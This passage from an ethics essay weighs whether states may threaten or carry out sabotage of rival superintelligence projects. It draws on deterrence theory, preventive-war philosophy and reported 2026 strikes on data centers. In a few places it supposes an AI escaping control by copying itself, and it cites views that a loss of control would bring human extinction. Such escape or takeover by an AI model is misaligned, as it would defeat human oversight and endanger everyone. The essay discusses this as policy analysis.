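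Someone who supports broader threats could answer that the rival has already started a war. Hendrycks and Khoja write that states can consider a bid for dominance through superintelligence an act of war. If it is one, the defending state might be entitled to attack air bases or weapons factories that the rival would use to exploit its lead, and those attacks would have a purpose other than punishment. But even in an ordinary war, the defending state would not be entitled to attack patients in the capital to pressure their government.

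Public announcements often won't make clear which kind of threat a government is making. Hendrycks and Khoja think some ambiguity helps deterrence, and a warning of "serious consequences" could refer to a computer virus or a bombing campaign. On Kavka's account of group intentions, a government intends the bombing if it has the aircraft and detailed plans for it and would probably follow those plans, even if its leaders have never said so.

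### Threats that come too late

Sabotage can become mere retaliation if it comes too late. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months to years, whereas they attribute to Abecassis an estimate of days to weeks. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis gives no figure but says others find it plausible that a recursion would move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond. He writes that waiting until AI systems can carry out a recursion means reacting about as late as anyone possibly could.

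Delaney also thinks that a process lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. He observes that a much slower process might never give the leader a decisive advantage, which would leave less reason for sabotage. A sudden breakthrough in algorithms could still catch a rival off guard, though he would be surprised to see one because progress has been fairly steady. A government should not be very confident in any of these forecasts.

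Whether a particular defender can act in time depends on how quickly it responds compared with how quickly the recursion produces superintelligence. Suppose that its spies need three weeks to notice a recursion and two more to confirm it, and that the government then takes a week to decide and act. The defender would have more than four months to spare if superintelligence were six months away when the recursion began, but would act four weeks too late if it were two weeks away. It could save time by skipping the confirmation, but then it would wreck more harmless projects.

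The defender may also find it hard to say when the recursion began. Abecassis and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a rival advances in steps so small that none clearly crosses the red line. AI systems might do 90 percent of a laboratory's research in March and 95 percent in April. A government that waits for an unmistakable sign may see it only when the work is nearly complete.

Sabotage may come too late to stop a rival's superintelligence. If the rival controls the system, it has probably copied the model to other sites. If it has lost control, the AI may have copied itself. Destroying the original data center would then leave the danger unchanged. A strike that could no longer stop the superintelligence would be wrong if it killed night-shift workers or did other serious harm. Corrupting the files at the original site would be equally futile, but hardly a grave wrong.

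A real defender would seldom know it was too late. Like the president in Lewis's defense of nuclear retaliation, it might hope there was still something to save. But the harm it can justify shrinks with the chance of success. Suppose the disaster would do 100 units of harm and the defender has a one-in-twenty chance of acting in time. On expected harm alone, the response is worthwhile only if it does less than 5 units of harm. Quiet sabotage might meet that standard, but a missile strike with a serious risk of war would not.

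The paradox is sharpest when a threat could deter a rival from building a superintelligence even though the retaliation would come too late to stop it. Suppose the rival would need several months to turn a superintelligence into better weapons, and the defender's nuclear missiles would still work during that time. If the defender sincerely threatened to fire them at the rival's cities as soon as a superintelligence existed, the rival might never build one. This would be the Cold War threat with a new trigger, and carrying it out would be just as wrong. But if a superintelligence could disarm everyone immediately, the defender could not sincerely make this threat, because it would know it would have no missiles left to fire.

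A defender can reduce the risk of acting too late by drawing its red line earlier. Abecassis would draw it much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. These are easier to monitor than research inside a laboratory, though he accepts that restricting them would delay some of the benefits of AI. An early red line keeps the sabotage from becoming retaliation, but the defender then has to justify wrecking a chip factory years before anyone could use its products to build a superintelligence, and perhaps when nobody intended to.

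### Attacks and threats of reprisal in 2026

Governments repeatedly attacked data centers in 2026 and threatened to attack more. None of them said they were trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. The attacks show instead that governments can target data centers for the older purposes of weakening, retaliating against, or frightening an enemy.

The first took place after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1. Soon afterward, an attack in Bahrain damaged a third, possibly because a drone landed nearby. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Amazon concluded in September that it could not recover data customers had stored only at two of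 the damaged facilities.

Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, had struck the centers to identify their role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. This is a strange reason because, as Just Security points out, an attacker has to establish what a building is for before bombing it. According to Lawfare, Iran also made the more familiar argument that the American military had used the centers for intelligence analysis and war simulations. American and Israeli forces also reportedly bombed at least two data centers on March 5.

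The Guard later claimed further attacks that were more plainly reprisals. IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* quotes it as saying it had hit an Oracle center in Dubai and an Amazon center in Bahrain, after warning that it would respond to the killing of Iranians. W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* reports that the Guard claimed another strike on Amazon in Bahrain, in retaliation for American attacks on a nuclear power plant that Iran was building. Neither outlet could confirm the claims.

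Whether the March strikes were wrong depends largely on what the data centers were doing. According to Just Security, the law of armed conflict permits an attack on a data center if the center makes an effective contribution to military action, damaging it would give the attacker a definite military advantage, and the harm to civilians would not be excessive. A center that processes intelligence or runs military AI could meet these conditions. If the Amazon centers met them, Iran had a reason other than revenge to attack them, and a threat to do so would resemble the cases Lewis called unparadoxical.

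Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) defends a view close to Iran's, arguing that Washington had made civilian AI infrastructure in the Gulf inseparable from its military operations. American forces had used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to help identify targets in Iran. But Amazon's cloud has servers in many countries, so this does not show that the military used the centers Iran struck. Just Security found no public information that any military had used those centers, and thought it unlikely that the United States would trust them with its most sensitive work. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. On the public evidence, then, Iran has not justified the strikes.

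Lawyers also disagree about how to judge an attack on a data center that serves both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military target, so the attacker need not count the destruction of the civilian servers inside as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count it. SMEX, a digital-rights organization, holds that data centers should not be lawful targets. Morally, the Red Cross view seems best. Losing its records harms a hospital whether or not an army rents servers in the same building, but a general ban would let an army protect its targeting software by running it in the same data center as the records.

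Russia and Ukraine began attacking each other's data centers in the autumn. Russian forces hit several in Kyiv in late September. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports strikes on September 25 and 26, the second of which interrupted several television channels. Russia's Defense Ministry said the centers processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. The next day it posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox".

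Ukraine struck back in October with drone attacks on three of the six Russian data centers run by Yandex, which is often called Russia's Google. The attacks came on the night of October 7, on October 9 and that weekend, and Yandex's customers had trouble with email, taxis, food orders and payments (Antoniuk, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, 2026). By October 23, Ukrainian drones had also hit a data center belonging to the bank Sber and a server farm belonging to the social network VKontakte (Euronews, *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities*, 2026).

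The Yandex sites reportedly housed all three of the company's supercomputers for training AI models, so the attacks looked much like the sabotage that MAIM envisages, but they had a different purpose. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russia had been attacking Ukraine's data centers and that "we always respond in kind." *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson 2026) places the strikes within a wider campaign against Russia's economy. The Council on Foreign Relations expects them to set Russian AI back further but to have minimal effect on the global race, since a Kremlin-aligned university estimates that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

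Ukraine's response would be wrong only if the Yandex centers had no military role that justified attacking them and the harm to ordinary Russians was serious. The harm was widespread but mostly mild. Early reports mentioned no casualties at the first site, and Yandex said none of its employees were hurt at the second. Attacks on economic targets can do much more harm. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* describes drone strikes in July that killed eight workers at two warehouses of a Russian online retailer.

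Unlike Kavka's nation N, Ukraine could also hope that hitting Yandex would discourage the next Russian attack on Kyiv, so its reprisal had a purpose beyond revenge. The objection is that such a reprisal works by making life worse for people who did not order the attacks on Kyiv. That objection would be very strong if Russians were dying because ambulances could not find them, but it is much weaker if they only have to hail a taxi on the street. A threat to cause so little trouble raises the moral paradox only weakly, if at all.

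Iran's latest threats fit the paradox better. On October 12, Iranian state media carried an interview with Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. The headline of Press TV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026) extends the threat to data centers and AI sites across West Asia. Rezaei repeated the threat in a CNN interview broadcast on November 30, saying, "This time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers" (quoted in Landymore, *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*, 2026).

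*Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that Rezaei said Iran could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" and that no American family's investments would escape it. This is a punishment threat, to be carried out if the United States attacks Iran again. It relies on losses to people who would not have ordered that attack. If every American investor had sold their AI holdings beforehand, the threat as Rezaei described it would lose much of its force.

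Iran can defend its threat as an attempt to prevent a war. If a new American attack would be unjust and kill many Iranians, and the threat is likely to prevent it, Iran has the same kind of reason for its intention as Kavka's nation N. Iran could also argue that the centers would help the American military. But a data center's economic importance does not make it a lawful target, and carrying out the threat would be wrong if the centers had no significant military use and the attacks killed workers or impoverished millions of people. Much of the harm would also fall on the Gulf states where the centers are located, even if their governments had opposed the war.

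How much harm the attacks would do depends on whether Rezaei's forecast is right. Investors recover from many losses, and a fall in share prices is far less bad than a burning city. If the attacks only lowered share prices, Iran's threat would not meet Kavka's requirement of very great harm. If they caused the crisis he predicts, the threat would be more frightening and carrying it out would be harder to justify.

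One way to recognize a threat of reprisal is to ask what would make the building safe. The rival at the desert facility can protect it by not starting a recursion. But Ukraine would still have had its stated reason to attack even if Yandex had switched off its supercomputers for good. Rezaei's threat also covers data centers that American companies are still building, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*. Nobody is training a superintelligence in an unfinished data center, and its owners could not satisfy Iran by promising never to train one there.

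## When force may be used before an attack

The threat against the desert facility escapes Kavka's paradox only if the sabotage would be permissible. The rival has not attacked anyone, and the danger from its project may be months or years away, so sabotaging it would be preventive force. Most lawyers and many philosophers condemn preventive force. But they mainly have wars in mind, and some of their objections apply much less to wrecking a machine than to bombing an army.

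### From the *Caroline* to sufficient threat

In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. According to Duke University's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state who took up the incident with the British, held that a state may defend itself before it is attacked only in circumstances that are "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation."

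Lawyers still judge force used before an attack by these words. The United Nations Charter appears stricter, since it permits self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan reports that many lawyers think this rules out even pre-emptive force, and that the illegality of preventive war is not in dispute. He regards its morality as an open question.

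Lee criticizes imminence as a moral test in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11* because it doesn't settle how soon an attack has to be, and because it is unclear why a difference in time should matter morally. He prefers to ask whether the enemy has begun something that it can hardly reverse, an idea he takes from the lawyer Yoram Dinstein. David Rodin, who studies the ethics of war at Oxford, gives an example in Gildea's *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?* (2026), a podcast interview. Someone pulls the lever of a machine that will kill you in a year. If today is your only chance to stop the machine, you may do so, because the attack has already begun.

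The political theorist Michael Walzer proposed a looser test in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that a state may strike first if its enemy has shown that it intends to do harm and is preparing actively enough to make that intention dangerous, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. Walzer thought that Israel met this test in 1967, when it attacked Egypt after Egypt had massed troops near the border and closed a strait to Israeli ships. Under his test, Israel did not have to prove that Egypt would attack within days.

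Walzer did not extend this permission to wars fought only to preserve a balance of power. European governments had often claimed a right to fight a neighbor because it was growing too strong. They argued that the balance was worth preserving and that fighting now was better than fighting later. Walzer replied that states which accepted this reasoning would fight "innumerable and fruitless wars", and that nobody could do the necessary calculations. He also objected that such a war kills soldiers who are "engaged in entirely legitimate (non-threatening) activities." Hendrycks and Khoja defend the threat of sabotage partly as a way to keep some balance of power. By Walzer's test, that reason would not be enough without evidence that the rival meant to do harm.

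### If every state could strike early

Luban (2004), in *Preventive War*, develops Walzer's worry about endless wars into an argument about rules. He judges a rule by the results it would have if most states followed it most of the time. He asks what would happen under a rule that let a state go to war against a growing threat whenever striking first was better than waiting.

Many more wars would become permissible. Luban lists pairs of rivals, such as North Korea and Japan or Ethiopia and Eritrea, that could each claim a right to attack the other as soon as it had a military advantage. The decision to attack would also depend on guesses about what a foreign government might do years later, which that government may not know itself. Reasonable people disagree about such guesses, and people guess badly when they are frightened. The rule would also create some of the threats it was meant to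 remove, because each rival would have to fear a preventive attack by the other. Luban adds that governments could exaggerate threats in bad faith, but he gives this less weight because his other objections hold even for honest governments.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the guesses. Let E be the harm of a war fought now, L the harm of the war it is meant to prevent, and p the chance that the later war would otherwise happen. Fighting now reduces the expected harm only if

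$$E < pL$$

If the later war would be three times as bad, its probability has to be greater than one in three to justify fighting early. A government that calls the war inevitable treats its probability as 1, so any advantage in fighting early seems to be enough. Lee quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who thinks governments can almost never be sure enough of a future war to justify starting one.

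Lee would add the harm that a preventive war does to everyone else. It sets a precedent, which makes the next preventive war less shocking, and gives other aggressors a pretext. It also weakens deterrence, because states have less reason to behave peacefully if doing so doesn't protect them from attack.

Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, thinks that even Luban underrates this last danger, which the strategist Thomas Schelling had described during the Cold War. As long as states rarely attack first, each can safely wait, and their waiting keeps first attacks rare. Once they accept preventive war, one state may have to attack another because the other may be about to attack it, and the other may be about to attack only because it fears the same.

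Shue makes an exception for enemies who are determined to attack regardless of what anyone else does, since a threat of preventive attack gives them no new reason to attack. But the threat must specify whom it covers. A vague one gives governments that had no plans for war a reason to strike first, although vagueness may help an ordinary deterrent threat.

These predictions are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited. Dipert, a philosopher writing soon after the invasion of Iraq, argued that game-theory simulations refute the common view that permitting preventive war would lead to more wars. A simulation can show that this view does not follow from logic alone, but real governments may be more fearful or less well informed than simulated ones. Rodin finds the common view intuitively right but thinks nobody has good evidence about such long-term effects. Luban relies on history, arguing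 that the states that treated war as an ordinary instrument of policy killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century. That history supports a strong presumption against a general permission for preventive war, but it is weaker evidence against a narrow one.

Luban argues that a state may wage preventive war only against a rogue state that threatens it. By a rogue state he means one with a militaristic government, an ideology that approves of violence, a record of acting on that ideology, and a growing ability to do harm. His model is Germany in the mid-1930s. An attack by such a state may be years away and still be very likely, and Luban thinks a very high probability can justify preventive war as imminence justifies pre-emption.

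He sees a danger in this substitution. Let T be the probability at which an attack counts as imminent, and let p now be the chance of an attack in any one year. The number of years until the total probability reaches T is

$$N = \frac{\log(1-T)}{\log(1-p)}$$

If T is 80 percent and p is 10 percent, N is a little over 15 years. A state could therefore call an attack imminent even though its rival probably had no intention of attacking and might only change its mind someday. Luban rejects this way of counting and requires the high probability to come from what the rival is doing and has done before.

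He adds other limits. Only the state in danger may act, so he thinks even a real Iraqi nuclear program might have justified a preventive war by Iran or Israel but not by the United States. The danger must be an armed attack on people's basic rights. If threats to prosperity counted, he argues, Japan could have justified its attack on Pearl Harbor, because the American navy could cut off its imports. The danger must also come from deliberate conduct, which could rule out force against a rival that lost control of its AI by accident.

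The weak point is the label "rogue state", which Shue observes is in practice applied to whichever government the attacker calls one at the time. Luban is aware of the problem. According to Byrne's (2011) review of a collection of essays on the subject edited by Shue and Rodin, Luban even suggested that one could reasonably suspect the United States of "veering toward rogue status".

### Liability before an attack

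A war that reduced total harm could still wrong the people it killed. McMahan complains that defenders of preventive war discuss the danger the attacker faces but forget to ask what the people under attack have done. People are liable to harm if they have lost the right not to be harmed in that way through their own conduct. A mugger with a knife is liable to a defensive blow, but a passerby is not, even if hitting the passerby would stop the mugger.

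McMahan imagines a five-year-old whose genes give him a more than 99 percent chance of becoming a serial killer. No treatment will help. He torments animals and bullies other children, but he has committed no crime. Perhaps we may isolate him for life, as we would quarantine someone, overriding his rights because the danger is so great. We would still wrong him, and we would owe him as good a life as we could provide. If preventive war were always like this, it would mean killing innocent people to avert a danger that might never come.

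But some people become liable before they attack. Suppose you have an illness that will paralyze you completely in about a week, and your enemy plans to kill you then. You have heard him discuss the plan and read the details in his diary. The police think you are delusional, and only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill him now if nothing else will save you. Unlike the child, he is already responsible for endangering your life.

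An earlier offense can also make someone liable. McMahan describes a violent husband who holds his wife captive for the two days before he leaves for military service abroad. The captivity alone would not justify killing him, but he is also likely to kill her before he goes, and the captivity makes that easier. McMahan thinks the two threats together can justify her killing him in his sleep. Cheating on his taxes would not help justify it, because it is unrelated to the danger to her.

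Finally, McMahan changes the paralysis case so that the enemy has made no plans, but has decided to kill you and told you so. McMahan thinks even this decision can make the enemy liable, because it greatly increases your risk of death.

Rodin would probably not go that far. He argues that because people have equal rights against each other, one of them must take a wrongful step before the other gains a right of defense. In his example, a man has been having an affair with the wife of a jealous and violent husband. The man sees the husband going through some papers and knows that they include a letter that will reveal the affair. The husband will almost certainly try to kill the lover when he finds it. Rodin says the lover may not kill the husband first, because looking through papers wrongs nobody.

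McMahan could agree about the husband, who hasn't yet decided to kill anyone. The disagreement appears to be over a wrongful decision that nobody has begun to act on. This matters little for governments, because one state can rarely know what another has decided unless it can see preparations. McMahan admits that evidence about intentions is almost never good enough to justify preventive action, and that the evidence is worse for states, where many officials with different aims shape the outcome.

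A preventive war would also mostly kill the wrong people. Suppose a few political leaders are secretly planning an invasion while their soldiers train as usual, unaware of the plan. The leaders may be liable to be killed, but an attacker would probably have to bomb the soldiers. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan considers whether the soldiers became liable by enlisting, since they agreed to obey orders that might be unjust. He finds this plausible but thinks it makes them only slightly liable, especially if they are conscripts. Some will have left the army before the invasion begins.

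McMahan goes further in his *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures* (2007), suggesting that soldiers can be liable without being at fault, because they chose to serve and had the bad luck to get leaders who plan aggression. Oddly, this means that someone who joined a peaceful army for admirable reasons may be liable, while someone who joined an aggressive army is not if its leaders have since reformed. Bad luck seems a weak justification for killing a person in his barracks, and McMahan himself calls the solution less satisfactory than one would like. He concludes that preventive war could be just in principle but that states can rarely justify one in practice.

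### The comparison with conspiracy

Many legal systems punish people who conspire to commit a crime, even if the police arrest them before they can carry it out. In his contribution to the collection Byrne reviewed, Luban compares a rogue state building weapons of mass destruction to a gang planning a murder, and argues that the state's intended victim may act as the police would.

Rodin replies that the comparison is self-defeating. Suppose that intending to attack and actively preparing to do so are together wrongful enough to give the other side a right of self-defense. A state with a declared policy of preventive war also intends to attack its enemies under certain conditions, and it buys weapons and draws up plans to do so. By the same standard, its enemies may attack it first. If they may, their preparations are no longer wrongful, and the state has lost its justification for attacking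 them.

The best answer is that conspiracy is wrong because of what the conspirators aim to do. Detectives who plan a raid on a gang's hideout also meet in secret and load their guns, but the gang gains no right to shoot them. Similarly, a state that prepares to stop an unjust attack has not done what the attack's planner has done. Gildea put a version of this answer to Rodin, who replied that each side in such a conflict sees itself as the defender and arms because it fears the other. This is an excellent reason to distrust a government's account of its own motives, but it does not restore the paradox, because one side may be right even when both believe they are defending themselves.

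Another weakness of the comparison is that conspirators get a trial. A state that acts alone usually has no court to go to, so it decides for itself what the evidence proves and then uses force. The evidence is also harder to interpret, because nearly every state with an army prepares for war. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, finds that international law hardly regulates such preparation, whether it consists of developing weapons, moving troops into position, or planting malicious software in a rival's networks. An accuser therefore has to show that a rival is preparing for an unjust attack, not just that it is preparing for war.

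### Permission beforehand and review afterward

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argue that preventive force is justified only within institutions that hold states to account, somewhat as a court would. They start from the premise that everyone's basic rights count, including those of people in the target state. Under an absolute ban on preventive force, some of these people could be left to die in a foreseeable disaster. But states that act on their own judgment will sometimes attack without good reason.

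Under their scheme, a state that wants to use preventive force first makes a contract with a diverse group of other states. It then presents its evidence to the UN Security Council and agrees to let an impartial body judge its action afterward. The state faces sanctions if that body finds that its claims were inaccurate or its use of force disproportionate. Those who opposed the action can also face sanctions if events show they were wrong. If the Security Council blocks the action, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

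A powerful state might refuse to pay, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it could put money in escrow before it acts. Suppose it deposits $10 billion and forfeits it all if the danger turns out not to be real. Exaggerating the danger would then be expensive, because a government that is 95 percent sure the danger is real expects to lose $500 million, while one that privately thinks the odds are even expects to lose $5 billion.

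Lee doubts that such procedures would help enough. A rule against striking first works partly because everyone can see who broke it, whereas deciding whether a future danger is grave enough requires controversial judgments. The states on the panel would also have their own interests and biases. These are real problems, although several biased judges may still be better than one if their biases differ. According to Byrne, Buchanan himself thinks that no preventive war so far has been justified.

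Secrecy is a greater difficulty, because a state that tells the Security Council how it plans to disable a laboratory gives the laboratory time to prepare. The state might show its evidence without revealing its method, or tell only a few judges sworn to silence, but either would weaken the scrutiny. Review after the operation is easier to combine with secrecy, but the state would have to admit responsibility, which states that sabotage each other usually prefer not to do.

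### When the force is sabotage

Most of these writers were thinking about invasions and air raids. Byrne complains that the contributors to the collection never considered whether the Stuxnet worm counted as military action. The answer makes a large difference to the argument about liability, because the soldiers McMahan and Walzer discuss have a grievance on the grounds that the attacker would kill them, while a worm that ruins centrifuges kills nobody.

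People can be liable to small harms without being liable to large ones. An engineer who knowingly helps to build something that endangers millions of people may have no complaint if he loses a year's work, even if killing him would be murder. An engineer who knows nothing of the danger is more like the child in quarantine. Destroying his work would wrong him, but a serious danger could justify that much more easily than it could justify killing him. The saboteur could also pay him for his losses.

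Sabotage also avoids Lee's objection that a preventive war is likely to be disproportionate because it has to overthrow a government to remove the danger. A saboteur only has to disable the project. The objection from sovereignty remains, since a state that secretly breaks another state's equipment is interfering on its territory. But few people think a property line should prevent someone from disabling a bomb in a neighbor's garage. It is harder to say how sure a state must be of the danger before it acts.

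Uncertainty remains a problem even when nobody dies. If E, the harm of the sabotage, is only a hundredth of L, the earlier calculation favors sabotage as soon as the chance of disaster exceeds one percent. By that standard a state could wreck many harmless projects, and their owners would have good reason to object. A state therefore needs a favorable calculation, evidence about the particular project, and some reason to hold the people behind it responsible.

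The argument from precedent may even be stronger for sabotage, because states are more likely to imitate something cheap and deniable than something as terrible as war. An undiscovered operation sets no public precedent, but it also escapes the review that Buchanan and Keohane want. Shue's vicious circle could appear in a milder form, with rivals hiding their own projects and each trying to sabotage the other's first. That would be far better than a nuclear exchange, though it could lead to one.

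In the same collection, Shue proposed four conditions for an early attack, which Byrne summarizes. The attack must do no more than eliminate the danger, be urgent, rest on solid and well-verified intelligence, and be consistent with principles that other states could accept. Sabotage can meet the first condition more easily than war can, but the intelligence condition is just as hard to meet, because a saboteur needs to know as much about the project as a bomber does.

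### Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor, which French engineers were building near Baghdad. McMahan thinks there is a very strong case that this was justified prevention. Iraq said the reactor was for electricity, but Iraq had plenty of oil. After Iran attacked the reactor in 1980, an official Iraqi newspaper wrote that it was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy" and that Iranians had nothing to fear. Iraq had also never signed an armistice after the 1948 war. Israel reasonably believed this was its last good chance, because the reactor was about to become active and bombing it after that would have released radioactive material.

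This comes close to the paralysis case. Israel had evidence of hostile intent, and waiting would have made defense much harder. But it had no evidence of a plan for a particular attack, and Iraq was years away from a bomb. Israel struck on a Sunday, when it expected the French engineers to be away. The raid still reportedly killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, which weakens McMahan's case because it relies on there being no innocent victims. The Security Council condemned the raid, and Just Security cites that condemnation to support the view that force against a threat that is not imminent is unlawful.

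The raid also seems to have strengthened Iraq's determination to build a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who drew on Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that Iraq had no real weapons program before the attack and started a secret one afterward. The new program had to take a slower technical route, but within a decade it was close to being able to make a bomb. If she is right, the reactor was less dangerous than Israel believed, and destroying it helped to create a more dangerous program. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended that program. McMahan cites Iraq's missile attacks on Israel during the same war as confirmation that Israel's fear was rational. The attacks show hostility, but not that the reactor would have produced a bomb.

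### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program in June 2025, and the United States joined. The attacks went well beyond the kind McMahan had defended. According to Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury*, the targets included air defenses, senior leaders and scientists as well as nuclear facilities. Traditional just war theory treats a scientist at home as a civilian. On McMahan's account, a scientist who knowingly builds a bomb for an unjust war may be more responsible for the threat than a conscript who guards the gate. The same reasoning could make many researchers targets. But responsibility alone doesn't settle whether killing a scientist is necessary or proportionate, and an attacker has to know what the scientist is working on and why.

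Defenders of the strikes could point out that Iran was violating its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. McMahan argues similarly that if Iraq had possessed banned weapons in 2003, this would have been the kind of offense that can make a state liable to preventive action, because the weapons would have been both evidence of a future attack and a means of carrying it out. Rodin's standard is stricter. He would want evidence that Iran had nuclear weapons or was very close to having them, and that it was very likely to try to use them. He says there was no such evidence.

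On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and began a much larger war. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the threat to the United States imminent. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* explains that he meant Israel was about to attack Iran, and Iran would then probably strike American bases. This is a poor argument for pre-emption. An Iranian attack on the bases might well have been wrong, but the threat arose from an ally's plans, and the United States could have tried to talk Israel out of them before going to war. If the Israeli attack was unjustified, it was also wrong for the United States to help.

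The American think tank JINSA offers a better defense in *You Bet This Is A War of Choice. Just Not America's*. It argues that the campaign continued a long armed conflict, so the attackers did not need to show an imminent threat. McMahan finds a similar idea in the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius. On this view, a state may not go to war only to prevent a distant danger, but if its enemy has already given it a just cause, it may also disarm that enemy to prevent future attacks. Iran had sponsored attacks on Israel and sometimes on American troops. Rodin agrees that a necessary and proportionate response to those attacks would be permissible, but he denies that the 2026 war was one.

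Just Security reports that Michael Schmitt, an expert on the law of war, had been open to the view that Israel's attack in June 2025 was lawful anticipatory self-defense. But shortly before the 2026 attack, he and two colleagues wrote that there was no longer a similar justification.

Rodin also argues that the war was unnecessary. Iran had accepted limits on enrichment and a system of inspections under the 2015 nuclear agreement, and the United States could have kept to it. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018 instead, so its leaders no longer had that option in 2026. But a government that gives up a peaceful alternative has a weaker claim that it was forced to fight.

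Estimates of what the June 2025 strikes achieved differ widely. An early American intelligence assessment, leaked within days, found that they had delayed Iran's program by a few months, while the Pentagon soon afterward estimated one to two years. TRT World Research Centre's *The War on Iran and the Unravelling of Legal Order*, from the research arm of Turkey's state broadcaster, notes that American and Israeli officials had called the strikes a victory that largely neutralized the program. Eight months later, their governments cited the nuclear threat as a reason for war. If the officials were right in June, the governments needed evidence that Iran had since rebuilt. A threat that was urgent again by February would also mean that the strikes had gained very little time.

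Nobody outside Iran's leadership can yet say whether the attacks made it more determined to build a bomb. International inspectors, who might have noticed a change, lost track of much of Iran's highly enriched uranium after the June 2025 strikes.

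## Judging whether a particular AI project may be sabotaged

Reactors and centrifuges have a recognized connection to bombs, but a data center full of AI chips might be training a superintelligence or a better translation program, and the two look much alike from outside. A government has to be clear about what danger it fears before it can judge how likely and how close that danger is. It then has to ask whether a measure milder than sabotage would remove the danger, who would be hurt by sabotage, and whether it may decide alone.

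### Two grounds for sabotage

Two dangers motivate MAIM: a rival could lose control of its superintelligence or use it to dominate everyone else. The first is a much better justification for sabotage.

Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and they think human extinction would probably follow. If they are right, such a project endangers everyone, including the rival's own people, so sabotage would protect the engineers whose work it ruined. The engineers have not consented, but neither has a sleeping neighbor whose door you break down because his house is on fire. Unlike the neighbor, though, the engineers may never agree that they were in danger.

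A defender who fears loss of control need not show that the rival is hostile. Villagers may put a barrier across the road to stop someone from driving through at a hundred miles an hour, even if the driver wishes them well. Luban requires that the danger come from deliberate conduct. A rival that knows the risk and takes it anyway meets this requirement, but one that had good reason to think its project was safe would not.

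The argument from fear of domination resembles the old argument for fighting a neighbor to preserve the balance of power, which Walzer rejected unless the neighbor had shown that it meant harm. A country does not wrong anyone just by becoming richer or better at research. Delaney points out that a state with a decisive advantage might not use it to overthrow its rival, because a confrontation would divert resources from its own growth and sacrifice the gains from trade. But he notes that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change, and he finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind the country once nobody could resist it.

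China could therefore reasonably fear an American superintelligence even without evidence that the United States planned to use it against China. But a reasonable fear does not make the people who inspire it liable to harm. The defender would have a stronger case if the rival's leaders had announced that they would use their superintelligence to disarm everyone else. They would then resemble McMahan's enemy who has told you he has decided to kill you.

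A defender that is doing the same research itself cannot easily justify sabotage by citing the risk of a loss of control. Suppose each of two projects has a 20 percent chance of ending in a loss of control, independently of the other. The chance that at least one does is 36 percent. If the defender sabotages its rival and carries on, the chance falls to 20 percent, but if both stop, it falls to zero. A government that keeps its own project going can hardly claim to be acting for humanity, and its rival would have as good a reason to sabotage it in return. Delaney expects that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, it would probably provoke escalation. He thinks a government worried enough to attack would probably also be willing to limit its own research in exchange for a slowdown.

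### Doubts about dominance

A superintelligence that could not overcome nuclear weapons would give its owner much less power over a nuclear-armed state. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence might be unable to overcome them. Governments can keep the computers that control their missiles off outside networks. Tiny drones might block many of the missile launchers with small explosions, but dozens of warheads could survive this. Delaney still sees about a 70 percent chance that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States builds a superintelligence alone. This is an estimate of what China will believe, and a false belief may explain an attack but can't justify one.

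James Fearon makes the case against dominance in more detail in an essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. To escape retaliation, a state would need to destroy its enemy's nuclear forces in one strike or build a nearly perfect defense. In a disarming strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, with no chance to rehearse them against the real target. A state worried about such a strike could add decoys. If its enemy's missile defenses became very good, it could smuggle bombs into the enemy's country or send them by underwater drone.

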